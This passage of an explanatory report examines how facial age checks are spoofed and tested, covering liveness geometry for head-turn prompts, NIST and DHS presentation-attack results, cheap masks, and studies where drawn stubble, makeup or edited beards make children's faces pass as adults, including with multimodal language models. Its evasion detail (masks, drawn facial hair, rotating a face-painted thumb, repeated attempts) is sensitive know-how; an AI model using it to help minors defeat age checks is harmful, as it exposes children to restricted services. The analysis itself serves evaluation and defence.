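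An age check that passes only a tight face crop to its PAD model would discard the same evidence. It makes more sense to give the PAD model the whole frame and use the crop only for the age model.

Some devices can capture more than an ordinary colour image. Ngan and colleagues list depth sensors, near-infrared light and flashing lights as possible aids, but tested none of them. In *The Spoofing Problem*, Lovell (2025) quotes Vir Phoha, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, who thinks age checks are "highly susceptible to spoofing" partly because a user's own camera is unlikely to have hardware that can test for signs such as blood flow or sweat. This is an expert's opinion, not a test result, and in the government tests described below, some systems did very well on ordinary phones, though many didn't.

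A test for blood flow wouldn't necessarily help with a thumb either, because a thumb has a pulse.

### How software measures a head turn

In an active check, the user must blink, open their mouth or turn their head when prompted, and the software uses facial landmarks to detect whether they did.

For a head turn, it can compare the tip of the nose with the outer corners of the eyes. Let x_L and x_R be the horizontal positions of the eye corners in the image, and x_N the position of the nose. The offset of the nose is

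q = (x_N − (x_L + x_R)/2) ÷ ((x_R − x_L)/2)

This is 0 when the nose is halfway between the eye corners and 1 when it is level with one of them. Now suppose the eye corners are a distance a on either side of the middle of the face, and the nose sticks out a distance d in front of them. When the head turns by an angle θ, the eye corners appear at −a cos θ and a cos θ, and the nose at d sin θ. Dividing gives

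q = (d/a) × tan θ

This ignores perspective, which matters when the camera is very close. If a is 45 mm and d is 40 mm, and the software finds the eye corners at pixels 40 and 80 and the nose at pixel 70, then q is 0.5 and the head has turned by about 29 degrees. Another method fits a standard three-dimensional head to all the landmarks and finds the rotation that best matches their positions. For a mouth prompt, the software can divide the gap between the lips by the width of the mouth.

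All of these calculations use only coordinates, so they can show that the points moved as the prompt required, but not what moved them. The game character that passed Discord's check could open its mouth, so the points on its lips moved apart as a person's would.

A head turn is somewhat harder to imitate with a flat picture. The nose on a print doesn't stick out, so d is 0 and q stays at 0 however far somebody rotates the paper. The prompt should therefore stop a rigid photograph in principle, though a landmark model trained on heads may misplace the points on a tilted picture. A video of a person turning their head could pass, because the points in it move correctly while the screen stays still.

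A face drawn on a thumb falls between a print and a head. The drawing has no nose that sticks out, but it lies on a rounded surface, so its centre is a little nearer the camera than its edges. If the drawn eyes are at an angle φ on either side of the centre of a cylinder, the offset is

q = tan(φ/2) × tan θ

With φ at 40 degrees, turning the thumb by 30 degrees gives a q of about 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the head in the example above. The thumb therefore produces about two-fifths of the head's signal, in the right direction. Whether that is enough depends on how large a turn the check requires.

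A stricter check could test whether the turn calculated from q matches the change in the distance between the eyes. From a q of 0.21, the software would calculate a turn of only 13 degrees, which should bring the eyes about 3% closer together in the image. On the thumb they would be 13% closer, because it actually turned 30 degrees. The software can measure this change relative to the distance from the eyes to the mouth, which stays the same when the thumb turns sideways. Jitter in the landmarks would limit how small a mismatch the software could detect.

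This geometry also weakens Machine Heart's suggestion that the natural tremor of a finger satisfied the liveness check in the thumb clip. A tremor mostly moves all the points together, and the formula for q cancels out such shifts. A tremor could pass a crude check that only looks for differences between frames, but it wouldn't look like a head turn. If the clip is genuine and the check did ask for a turn to the left and right, a simpler explanation is that somebody rotated the thumb.

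Unpredictable prompts help against recordings. If a check chooses three prompts in a row from four possible movements, with repeats allowed, a fixed recording has a 1 in 64 chance of matching. The protection weakens if the user can keep trying. It does not stop a character that someone controls live or a person in a mask, because both can move as prompted.

### Results from NIST

NIST received 82 algorithms from 45 developers in January and February 2023. All the algorithms were passive and used only ordinary colour images. NIST tested them on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still pictures. It described the attack types that several developers could detect well and kept the others secret.

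The table shows APCER for algorithms looking for impersonation in still pictures. Each algorithm's threshold rejected 1% of genuine faces.

| Type of attack | Pictures | Best algorithm | Tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, frame and hands usually visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Silicone mask covering the whole head | 207 | 0% | 6% |
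| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

The best algorithms clearly could stop photographs, but this doesn't show that PAD in general can, because the other 72 algorithms did no better than the last column. The zero for silicone masks is less certain, because even a system with a true error rate of 1.4% has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 207 independent pictures.

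A good result on photographs also did not reliably predict a good result on other attacks. One algorithm from ID R&D missed no photos or screens in the first row and 0.5% in the second, the best result on the zoomed pictures, but it missed 42% of the attacks of types 4 and 7.

An algorithm from CyberLink missed 1% of the silicone masks when checking for impersonation, but 60% in the same pictures when checking for people avoiding recognition. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers aim the two functions at different attacks. An age check fits neither category, so a developer who buys PAD for age checks should test it on the attacks that minors are likely to try.

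Yoti, whose check rejected the game character on Bluesky, submitted two algorithms, and neither ranked in the top ten for any type of attack in the table. This is weak evidence about Yoti's product two years later, because NIST tested prototypes on stored pictures, without the rest of Yoti's software. Persona and Privately, which supply other checks in the news, did not take part.

Video helped some algorithms. In a test on 79 attack videos and matching stills, the ID R&D algorithm's APCER fell from 5% with stills to 3% with video, a difference of about two videos. Combining algorithms helped more consistently. Summing the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, although a phone would then have to run four models.

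### Attacks missing from the training data

NIST's secret attacks were all of publicly known types, so developers may have trained their algorithms on some or all of them. The difference between 0% on photographs and 13% on type 4 could mean that type 4 was missing from the training data, or that it is harder to detect.

To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers can train two copies of a PAD model, one with masks in the training data and one without. They set both thresholds to the same BPCER and test both copies on new masks. The difference in APCER is the effect of leaving masks out of the training data. Comparing masks with photographs in a single model doesn't measure this effect.

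*Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (Igene, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that tests algorithms on unseen attacks. The organisers were responding to the fact that methods with impressive results on standard datasets often perform poorly in real conditions.

A PAD model trained only on prints, screens and masks has had no training examples of a thumb with a face drawn on it. Its APCER for thumbs is separate from its APCER for photographs, and a low rate for photographs is no reason to expect a low rate for thumbs.

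### Results from the US Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two series of tests on systems that check identity remotely, including liveness checks of the kind an age check can use.

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that DHS recruited 660 people for the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration and carried out more than 1,200 attacks on six active and 15 passive systems. The attacks included paper masks, prints and videos on a screen, according to Biometric Update's *Facephi touts ‘exceptional results’ on RIVTD face liveness detection test*.

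Two active and two passive liveness systems stopped every attack. The median error rate on screens and prints was 2%, but one system accepted 88% of them, so it would have given an age check little protection against photographs.

The active systems often failed to accept genuine users. The median system accepted 85% of them, and the worst only 41%. Error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. This is a drawback in an age check, because people over 45 are the adults whose age is least in doubt. The median passive system made no errors on genuine users, although the worst accepted only 62%.

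Results also varied by phone. ID R&D's passive system stopped every attack and kept BPCER within the 3% limit on two Android phones, but exceeded it on an iPhone 14, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. The only other passive system that stopped every attack exceeded the limit on all three phones. If Phoha's pessimism about consumer cameras means that they can't support good PAD, it goes too far, but a result on one phone may not hold on another.

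DHS tested six active and 12 passive liveness detection systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports the results, which came out in March 2026. Three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for APCER, the share of attacks wrongly accepted as genuine, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. That system, from Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER (the share of genuine users wrongly flagged as attacks) below 0.5%. Idemia's active system had an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%, and took users 23 seconds on average.

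Paravision's product chief said that passive checks are no longer weaker than active ones. The results for his company's system support this, but those for the other 11 passive systems don't. The comparison is also uneven, as *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a press release from another company in the test, points out. DHS ran the passive systems on stored samples, while the active systems had to guide real people through the whole process. An active system could therefore do worse because someone misunderstood a prompt, a risk the passive systems didn't face.

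Identy.io advertises that its active system was the only one of the 18 to accept no attacks. The system also refused 6% of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*.

### The 22-dollar "old man" mask

Researchers at the University of Melbourne and Princeton University ran the best-known test of masks on age checks. Lavoipierre (2025) describes their early findings in *VPNs, 'Old Man' Masks, and AI*, an article for the Australian broadcaster ABC News. The researchers tested three leading age estimators that they expected Australian platforms to use. They tried "old man" masks, one of which cost 22 Australian dollars, as well as a Guy Fawkes mask, joke glasses with a nose and moustache, silly expressions and video-game characters.

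Most of these tricks did not work reliably, but repeated attempts fooled all three systems. Shaanan Cohney of the University of Melbourne said that he and his students had each succeeded "a bunch of times" in about 20 minutes of playing around. He stressed that the findings were preliminary. The article does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate an APCER.

It is also unclear whether the systems had PAD switched on. The researchers used testing interfaces that the suppliers provide to demonstrate their products. Iain Corby, head of the Age Verification Providers Association, replied that researchers sometimes use demonstration systems without all the security controls. Cohney said that the companies offer these interfaces as evidence that their technology has no vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable complaint about the companies' marketing, but it doesn't show whether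 PAD was on during the tests.

What the study shows depends on whether presentation attack detection (PAD) was running. Without PAD, a mask only has to be detected as a face and estimated to be old, which is not surprising for a mask with wrinkles. If PAD was running, the systems failed to detect an attack that costs less than a video game. The researchers could resolve this by recording the result of each stage for every attempt, or by repeating the tests with the same masks on a platform's live age check.

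A mask on a living person is harder for PAD to detect than a photograph because it has depth, moves naturally with the head, and leaves the wearer's real eyes visible. Asking the person to turn their head does little to expose it. Asking them to open their mouth may help if the mask is stiff, but otherwise PAD has to rely on the material and the edges. NIST's best results on silicone masks show that software can do this, but an algorithm trained on silicone might miss a cheap party mask.

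Corby said that some providers might catch 97% of attacks and others 98%. That is compatible with what Cohney saw. If a check misses 3% of attacks, someone who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of getting through at least once, compared with 9% for someone limited to three attempts. These figures are rough because they assume that attempts are independent, and real ones aren't fully so. Corby blamed platforms in Britain for allowing unlimited attempts, which let people find out what worked.

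### When the suppliers' reply holds

Suppliers answer reports of spoofing by pointing to the ISO/IEC 30107 standards. Biometric Update calls liveness detection in line with these standards "table stakes" for age checks, meaning that every serious product has it. Some services have evidently run without it, though. The same article mentions AVS Group, which received a British penalty of at least £1 million because its age checks had no liveness detection.

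The standards for PAD specify how to evaluate it and which error rates to report, as Ngan and colleagues explain, but they don't in themselves guarantee that a check with PAD has a low error rate. "Tested to ISO/IEC 30107" therefore means little without the type of attack and the results. A laboratory can add its own pass mark, as iBeta does for photographs. A pass is then good evidence that the check detects ordinary photographs, if the platform keeps the settings that the laboratory tested.

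Corby told ABC News that one client had asked for many of the security controls to be removed. A laboratory test that uses only photographs doesn't show whether a check can catch masks or thumbs. Attackers can also substitute video before it reaches the model, which requires separate tests. Europe has a technical specification for these, CEN/TS 18099.

Tombs (2024) reports that FaceTec, a company that sells liveness detection, had for years offered a large reward to anyone who could beat its system and had never paid out. The unclaimed reward suggests that an easy, universal trick against FaceTec is unlikely. It is weaker evidence about other products, and a teenager who gets into Snapchat with a mask has little reason to report it to a supplier. Tombs also accepts that no company claims to stop every spoof.

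Evidence from live services suggests that these checks often fail in practice. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) assessed age checks on adult websites in four European countries and found failures against cheap, widely available attacks. Corby said that suppliers had fixed the game-character trick as soon as they noticed it, though perhaps not all had done so yet. In Cohney's early tests, game characters still fooled the checks some of the time.

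Tombs points out that Australian law requires platforms to make only reasonable efforts to keep out users under 16, and that a few will still get through, according to Biometric Update. A check that stops nearly all photographs and limits attempts could meet that standard even if some teenagers beat it with a mask. A regulator could judge whether a check meets the standard if its APCER were published for each type of attack, measured on the check as the platform runs it.

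## Makeup and drawn facial hair on a real face

A child with a drawn-on moustache still has a live face, so a liveness check is correct to accept it. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem* reports that Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of the test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics, made a similar point at an industry workshop. He said that someone who puts on makeup to look older is presenting both an attack and a live face, so liveness checks will inevitably fail in most age-estimation scenarios. "Most" seems too strong, since the same checks can catch photographs and screens, but he is right about makeup.

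Roblox told The Daily Dot that its age check uses "liveness" signals and fraud checks to flag makeup and digital filters. A supplier can train a model to detect cosmetics and include it in the liveness check. But many adults wear makeup. If 30% of adult users do, and the detector flags 90% of them, it flags 27% of all adult users. To flag only the makeup that makes people look older than they are, the software would need their real ages, which the check is meant to estimate. The age model therefore has to handle most altered faces without help from the detector.

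### Facial hair as a shortcut

Age models are vulnerable to drawn facial hair because of shortcut learning, relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not do so in use. Sarridis and colleagues give the example of a gender classifier that learned to treat blond hair as a sign of being female because most of the blond people in its training set of celebrity photographs were women.

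Facial hair is a better clue than that, because puberty causes it. A model that uses it to estimate age is relying on real evidence, but a child can draw facial hair on their face.

Suppose 20% of the people aged 13 or over in the training pictures have visible facial hair, but only 0.1% of the younger children do. Facial hair is then 200 times as common in the older group. If the rest of a face suggests only a 5% chance that the person is 13 or over, the odds are 1 to 19. Stubble multiplies them by 200:

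(1/19) × 200 ≈ 10.5, and 10.5 ÷ (1 + 10.5) ≈ 91%

This is a sensible conclusion as long as children don't draw on stubble. If 2% of the younger children who take the check do, and the model can't tell ink from hair, facial hair is only about 9.5 times as common in the older group. The same face then has a 33% chance of belonging to someone aged 13 or over, but the model still uses the old ratio. (The example treats facial hair and the rest of the face as independent evidence, which is a simplification.)

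Ordinary training does little to stop a model from treating every dark, speckled chin as a beard. Hardly any photographs in a normal collection show a child with drawn-on stubble, so this mistake adds almost nothing to the model's training error.

### Four drawings and seven models

Sarridis and colleagues measured the effect of makeup and drawn facial hair on pictures of children from three public collections. Software drew beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick on each face, using facial landmarks to position the drawing. Each altered picture differs from the original only in the drawing. The drawings are deliberately crude, to resemble what a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics.

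Seven models then estimated the age of each face, and any face estimated at 13 or over passed the check. The children were aged 6 to 12 in the UTKFace collection and 3 to 9 in FairFace. The third collection, Adience, gives only age ranges. One of the ranges used was 8–13, so a few of the "underage" faces may belong to 13-year-olds, who should pass.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of correctly refused children whom the model accepts after an alteration. If a model correctly refuses 80 of 100 children, then accepts 20 of those 80 when they have stubble, its flip rate is 25%. The table averages the flip rates over the three collections. The errors come from a separate set of unaltered pictures, half of which show people old enough to pass.

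| Model | MAE, unaltered faces | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye makeup | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 5.1 years | 55.0% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 1.0% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 years | 23.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| FairFace | 3.4 years | 19.0% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 years | 18.0% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 years | 16.2% | 28.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 years | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
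| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 years | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| **Average** | **5.1 years** | **20.8%** | **9.9%** | **4.8%** | **2.5%** |

The first three models are networks trained to estimate age. MetaCLIP2 and SigLIP2 began as models that match pictures with text, and an outside developer later trained versions of both on age groups. The last two are multimodal language models, which had to reply with a single number.

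The highest flip rate in the study was 61.4%, for MiVOLO with stubble on the FairFace collection (one of the models is also called FairFace). Stubble raised MiVOLO's estimates by about seven to nine years on average, depending on the collection. In one example, stubble made four of the seven models classify a 6-year-old as 13 or over, and lipstick made five do so.

Different models also seem to have learned different shortcuts. Lipstick affected SigLIP2 more than stubble did, but stubble had by far the larger effect on MiVOLO.

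A model's accuracy on ordinary faces was a poor predictor of how well it resisted these disguises. ViT-Age and LLaVA-1.6 had almost the same average error, but stubble made about eight times as many children pass as adults with ViT-Age as with LLaVA-1.6. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's training data or design may explain its resistance, but they did not test either explanation.

On average, the models already accepted 12% of the children with bare faces, and drawn stubble raised this to 29%.

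### The moustache that did least

The moustache is the best-known trick, but it had the lowest average flip rate and changed the average age estimate by only 0.1 years. With MiVOLO, it even made children less likely to pass. On UTKFace, MiVOLO correctly refused 80.4% of children with bare faces and 86.7% of the same children with moustaches. Allowing for the few who flipped the other way, it refused about a third of the children it had accepted without a moustache.

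The quality of the drawing may be part of the reason. Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test using an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, to make realistic versions of the alterations. The flip rate rose from 2.5% to 15.7% for moustaches, from 20.8% to 36.3% for beards and from 4.8% to 9.8% for eye makeup, but fell slightly for lipstick, from 9.9% to 8.8%. The realistic moustache was the second most effective alteration, after the beard. A moustache that a child draws carefully with an eyebrow pencil may fall between the two versions, but nobody has measured where.

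### Which children flipped most

The rates also differed between groups of children. On the FairFace collection, drawn stubble changed the result from child to adult for 24.0% of Indian children, 23.7% of Black children, 17.7% of White children and 13.9% of East Asian children. A higher rate means the check protects that group less, because a drawing gets more of its children in. It doesn't mean the check wrongly refuses more people in the group.

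Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four alterations. The difference was clearest for eye makeup (4.8% against 2.4%) and lipstick (10.2% against 7.8%). For the moustache, the rates were nearly equal (2.0% against 1.9%). The study gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Retraining only the last step

An age model doesn't necessarily need new features to resist drawn-on alterations. Sarridis and colleagues left each model's features unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of them to sort people into underage and old enough. The training pictures included children with these alterations, equal in number to 1%, 5% or 10% of the underage examples.

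The researchers compared several training methods by the share of children the classifier correctly refused under whichever of the four alterations fooled it most. With MiVOLO's features and 1% altered pictures, ordinary training reached 59.2% and BPA reached 93.0%. BPA groups pictures with similar features and weights the groups so that examples contradicting the shortcut count for more. It cut MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble from 34.3% with ordinary training to 3.7%. At 1%, BPA was the best method for all seven models, but other methods sometimes did better with more altered pictures.

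This is encouraging because it suggests that MiVOLO's features already contain information that can separate drawn stubble from real stubble. The car detector that misclassified sea water used HOG features, which had lost the information needed to distinguish the water from a car, so a new final layer could not have fixed it.

However, the same software drew the stubble in the training and test pictures. The classifier may have learned to recognise only that software's stubble, and might still accept a child as an adult if the stubble is drawn with mascara. The measures also count only children, so a classifier that refused everybody would score perfectly. A supplier would need to check how many adults the repaired model turns away, especially men with real stubble.

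### Teenagers and the limit of 18

Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, studied the higher limit of 18. They took 329 pictures of people aged 10 to 21, of whom 168 were under 18, and used Google's image editor Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to add a full beard, grey hair, mature makeup or wrinkles, and then to combine these edits. They ran the edited pictures through eight age estimators. Five were specialised age models, including MiVOLO and DEX, and three were general models from Google and OpenAI that can answer questions about pictures.

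The attack conversion rate is the share of people estimated at under 18 before the edit and at 18 or over after it. It includes some 18- to 21-year-olds whose age the model had underestimated, so some of the conversions correct an error.

| Alteration | Conversion rate, specialised models | Conversion rate, general models | Average change in estimated age, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 57% | 31% | +3.6 years |
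| Makeup | 39% | 35% | 0.0 years |
| Wrinkles | 26% | 26% | +1.5 years |
| Grey hair | 20% | 28% | +2.1 years |
| All four | 72% | 63% | +7.7 years |

With a beard alone, the rates ranged from 28% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69% for DEX. In one selected example, a beard raised MiVOLO's age estimate for a 12-year-old from 13 to 33. With all four alterations, the rates ranged from 59% for GPT-5-Nano to 83% for DEX, although DEX's rate is based on only 41 pictures.

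Even without disguises, DEX accepted at least 111 of the 168 minors, about two-thirds, because it classified only 57 of the 329 people as under 18. The most accurate model, with an average error of 2.7 years, still accepted at least 60. These models had no safety margin. If an operator accepted only estimates of 25 or more, a 17-year-old whose estimate rose from 17 by the average 7.7 years would be narrowly rejected, at 24.7.

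Teenagers aged 15 to 17 were the most likely to cross the threshold of 18, because their estimates were already close to it. A beard that adds five years to the estimated age would get a 16-year-old past the check, but an 11-year-old would still be estimated at about 16.

Makeup converted more than a third of people even though the average estimate didn't change. Shen and colleagues think that makeup selectively pushes people near the threshold over it, but random variation could produce the same pattern. For example, an edit might change four people's estimates from 17, 17, 19 and 19 to 19, 15, 21 and 17. The average change is zero, but one of the two people first estimated to be under 18 is now estimated to be over 18, a conversion rate of 50%. The person who dropped from 19 to 17 doesn't affect the rate, because it only covers people first estimated to be under 18.

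The study by Sarridis and colleagues shows a similar effect. Eye makeup had a flip rate of 4.8%, but the share of children correctly refused fell by only 1.1 percentage points, because the makeup also lowered some age estimates. To separate the effect of makeup from chance, researchers could run each picture through the editor with an instruction to change nothing, then count how many people's estimates cross the age threshold. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the editor gives different results each time and that they did not measure how much this affects their findings.

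### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, facial hair was the most effective single alteration, and MiVOLO was vulnerable to it. The general models were also less affected by beards than most specialised models. That advantage shrank when Shen and colleagues combined all four alterations, and they do not claim the remaining difference is statistically significant.

Grey hair was the exception, raising the general models' age estimates by three to five years and the specialised models' by about one. The effect may be smaller in the specialised models because less hair is visible in their input images, if those are cropped tightly around the face.

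The conversion rates in Shen and colleagues' study are much higher than the flip rates in Sarridis and colleagues' study, at least partly because Shen's team used realistic beards instead of crude ones and many of their subjects were close to the threshold. The gap therefore doesn't show that teenagers are that much better at disguise. With realistic beards, Sarridis and colleagues found a flip rate of 36.3%, much closer to the 47% average in Shen's study.

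### What an edited picture leaves out

Both studies edited pictures instead of putting makeup on real faces. Real mascara can smudge, shine under a lamp or look flat when the wearer turns, and a video check would record this from several angles. Editing could therefore exaggerate the risk. It could also understate it, because a teenager can look at the result, change the drawing and try again, while the studies tested each edited picture only once.

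The image editor may also have made changes beyond its instructions. If it made a jaw heavier while adding a beard, the model would have responded to both. It also refused to edit some pictures, and 86% of the pictures missing from the beard test showed minors. Shen and colleagues think their rates may therefore be too low.

Shen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Cunjian Chen, Antitza Dantcheva and Arun Ross in which makeup, some of it real and some retouched, increased the average error of age estimates by up to 5.84 years. This is some evidence that real makeup affects age estimates, but the errors can be in either direction, so the figure doesn't show how many minors would pass an age check.

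Both recent studies also tested age models without a supplier's other checks. None of the models is known to be one that Yoti, Persona or k-ID uses, so the percentages are not pass rates for Discord or Roblox. The obvious next step would be to test photographs of real people wearing real makeup. Researchers could avoid using children by testing 18- to 21-year-olds against a threshold of 25.

### What children and parents report

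The best-known moustache story comes from Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a British report that combines a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents with seven focus groups. A mother in one of the groups said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check had estimated his age as 15.

Euronews (2026) retold one mother's account next to the survey's finding that 46% of children think age checks are easy to get past, so readers could easily mistake her account for a survey result. In the survey, 32% of children said they had bypassed a check in the previous two months, mostly by simple means such as entering a false birthdate (13%) or using someone else's login (9%). Only 3% had used a random photo to pass a facial check. None of these percentages covers drawn-on facial hair, although Internet Matters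 says that focus groups described it working more than once.

The moustache may not have helped the boy. Another 12-year-old told a focus group that Roblox had estimated his age at 15, and he didn't mention any disguise. An error of three years is only about twice the average Roblox claims, so it must happen to some children with bare faces. We would need the boy's result without the moustache to know whether it made a difference. An estimate of 15 would get him past a limit of 13, but not one of 16 or 18.

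The Age Verification Providers Association, the suppliers' trade body, blames poor products. It argues in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that a drawn moustache should not get past credible liveness detection, and that a system that let one through would fail certification tests. This is hard to reconcile with Allgrove's point, because the boy was alive and in front of the camera. A certificate for detecting photographs wouldn't show that a product can detect a drawn moustache either. However, the association is right that the facial-hair stories come only from focus groups and don't show how common the trick is.

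*From Phreaking to Sneaking* reports interviews with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16, who described a wider range of methods in the weeks after the ban began. One girl said a friend or acquaintance had worn red lipstick, and another said someone had passed in a Santa beard. A 15-year-old boy had heard of people using mascara to draw facial hair, and said a friend had done it. These stories are mostly second-hand, and people are less likely to repeat stories about failed attempts.

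A 14-year-old boy said he had passed Snapchat's face scan in the dark by looking serious and sucking in his cheeks. The darkness may have mattered more than the cheeks. Biometric Update reports that Christopher Gaul, a researcher at the face recognition company Cognitec, discussed this kind of error at the workshop where Allgrove spoke. He said that age models tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of older people, and that poor image quality pushes estimates further towards the average. The average is probably older than 14, so a dark picture would tend to raise the boy's estimated age. A quality check that rejects dark pictures would help in this case, but not when a child wears lipstick.

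### Roblox and the false moustache

Roblox's check has apparently both accepted and rejected drawn or false facial hair. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* says that, within a week of Roblox making the check compulsory for chat, a child fooled it by drawing a moustache and stubble on his face. If so, the stubble may have contributed more than the moustache, since it had a much higher flip rate in the tests.

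The Daily Dot reports that a TikTok user drew smile and worry lines on her face in a video, and Roblox placed her in the 21-or-over group. The article doesn't give her age, so the result may have been correct.

In May 2026, Roblox let NBC News bring several children to its headquarters to try the check. NBC News Clone's *How old are you really?*, a rewritten version of NBC's report, describes Cole Moretti, 11, who wore a false moustache to try to pass as older. The system placed him in the 9–12 group, and a Roblox vice president told him to tell his friends that the disguise doesn't work. Biometric Update gives his age as nine, but the 9–12 group would be correct for either age.

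This is good evidence that Roblox's check can estimate age correctly despite a bad false moustache, but it shows little else. Biometric Update comments that the disguise was not a serious attempt to deceive. The test was also a single attempt at the company's own offices, using the alteration that had the least effect in the study by Sarridis and colleagues. Even if false moustaches worked as often as the realistic ones in that study, about 16% of the time, a single attempt would still fail 84% of the time.

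Besides scanning faces, Roblox monitors when people play, which games they choose and how they write in chat to decide whom to check again. A drawn-on moustache doesn't change any of these signals, but Sarridis and colleagues don't establish how many wrongly accepted children they would catch.

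## How developers and independent laboratories test age checks

NBC's test of Roblox with a false moustache produced a single result, which is not enough to show how often the age check fails. To measure that, testers need a defined set of inputs, enough attempts to estimate a rate, and a rule for what counts as a pass. Independent testers mostly do this for one part of the system at a time. NIST runs age models on photographs of real people, and commercial laboratories attack liveness checks with photographs, videos and masks. The published tests of both kinds don't include a thumb with a face drawn on it, so a supplier can do well in both even if nobody has tried one on its system.

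### NIST's test of age models

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, reported the first results of NIST's current evaluation of age estimation. Developers volunteer their software, and NIST runs it as a closed box, looking only at the results. As NIST explained in its announcement, the test uses about 11.5 million photographs from American government files:

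| Photo set | Photographs | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | At US consulates in Mexico, mostly live, with some copied from paper photographs |
| Border | 2.7 million | With a webcam at border crossings, often at an angle or in poor light |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | After an arrest, with standard equipment |
| Application | 1.1 million | At US immigration offices, against a plain background and without glasses |

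NIST (2026) describes the same four sets in its result sheet for an algorithm submitted in June 2026.

Besides the mean absolute error, NIST reports the share of estimates within a given number of years of the true age, and the error rates at a given age threshold. For a legal limit of 18 and a threshold of 25, the false positive rate is the share of minors whose estimated age is 25 or more.

Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* analyses an update dated 6 November 2026, which covers up to 61 algorithms. The best results have improved a great deal since the 2024 report:

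| Measure | Best of 6 algorithms, 2024 | Best of up to 61, latest update |
|---|---|---|
| MAE on visa photographs, all ages | 3.1 years | 2.3 years (ROC) |
| Underage men estimated at 25 or over, border photographs | 6.5% | 0.2% (Intellicheck) |
| Underage women estimated at 25 or over, border photographs | 10.6% | 0.3% (Intellicheck) |

The larger number of entries can hardly explain falls in error this large, although the best of 61 will usually look better than the best of six even without any progress. Older figures are still in use. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives an error of 3.08 years, the best result in 2024.

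No company performs best on every measure. Innovatrics has the lowest error for people aged 13 to 17, at 1.45 years. Only one algorithm, from Idemia, kept its false positive rate below 1% for both sexes, on every type of photograph, at both the British and the American drinking age.

Averages can also hide large differences between groups. In the 2024 results, Neurotechnology's algorithm put the age of 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa at 25 or over, compared with 6% of those born in Eastern Europe.

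Hanaoka and colleagues made some allowance for who is likely to cheat. They combine the false positive rates at different ages into a measure they call ineffectiveness:

ineffectiveness = sum of (wᵢ × pᵢ × FPRᵢ) ÷ sum of (wᵢ × pᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, pᵢ is the probability that someone that age would try to defeat the system, and FPRᵢ is the false positive rate at that age. In their example, 60% of 17-year-olds would try, but only about 1% of 13-year-olds would. With equal numbers of people at each age from 13 to 17, the 17-year-olds account for about 64% of the result.

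They call this model ad hoc. Its false positive rates come from ordinary official photographs, so it describes minors who try to pass the check with their own undisguised faces. A tester could keep the formula and replace those rates with the measured success rates of a disguise.

Developers also run their own tests, sometimes on pictures closer to those their product will receive. Biometric Update reports that in a test on Yoti's own set of selfies, raising the age threshold from 21 to 25 cut the share of 14- to 17-year-olds accepted from 1.10% to 0.04%. Selfies are more relevant to a phone app than mugshots are, but Yoti chose and scored the test itself. The company cautions that results from different tests are directly comparable only when the image conditions are similar.

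### When refusing an image counts against the software

An algorithm may return no age, for example because its face detector finds no face or a quality filter rejects the image. NIST counts these cases in a separate failure-to-process rate, and the MAE covers only the images the algorithm processed.

In the August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues, an algorithm from the Czech Technical University failed to process 2.1% of mugshots of people aged 18 to 24. It processed about 7,800 fewer of these pictures than Cognitec's algorithm. Its mean absolute error of 3.5 years excludes the pictures it failed to process, so readers need both the error and the failure rate to judge the algorithm.

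Such failures are rare. In the 2024 tables, no algorithm failed on more than 0.3% of any photo set. A low rate is good when every picture shows a person, because customers have to retry or switch to another method after a failure, as Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* points out.

When an algorithm is given a picture of a thumb, failure to process is the correct result. NIST's evaluation cannot test for this, because all four of its image sets are official photographs of people. Sets this large may contain a few stray pictures of something else, but NIST reports no results for them. An algorithm that gave an age for every image would have a failure-to-process rate of zero, the best possible score. Hanaoka and colleagues note that deep neural networks operate on any array of pixels, whatever the pixels show.

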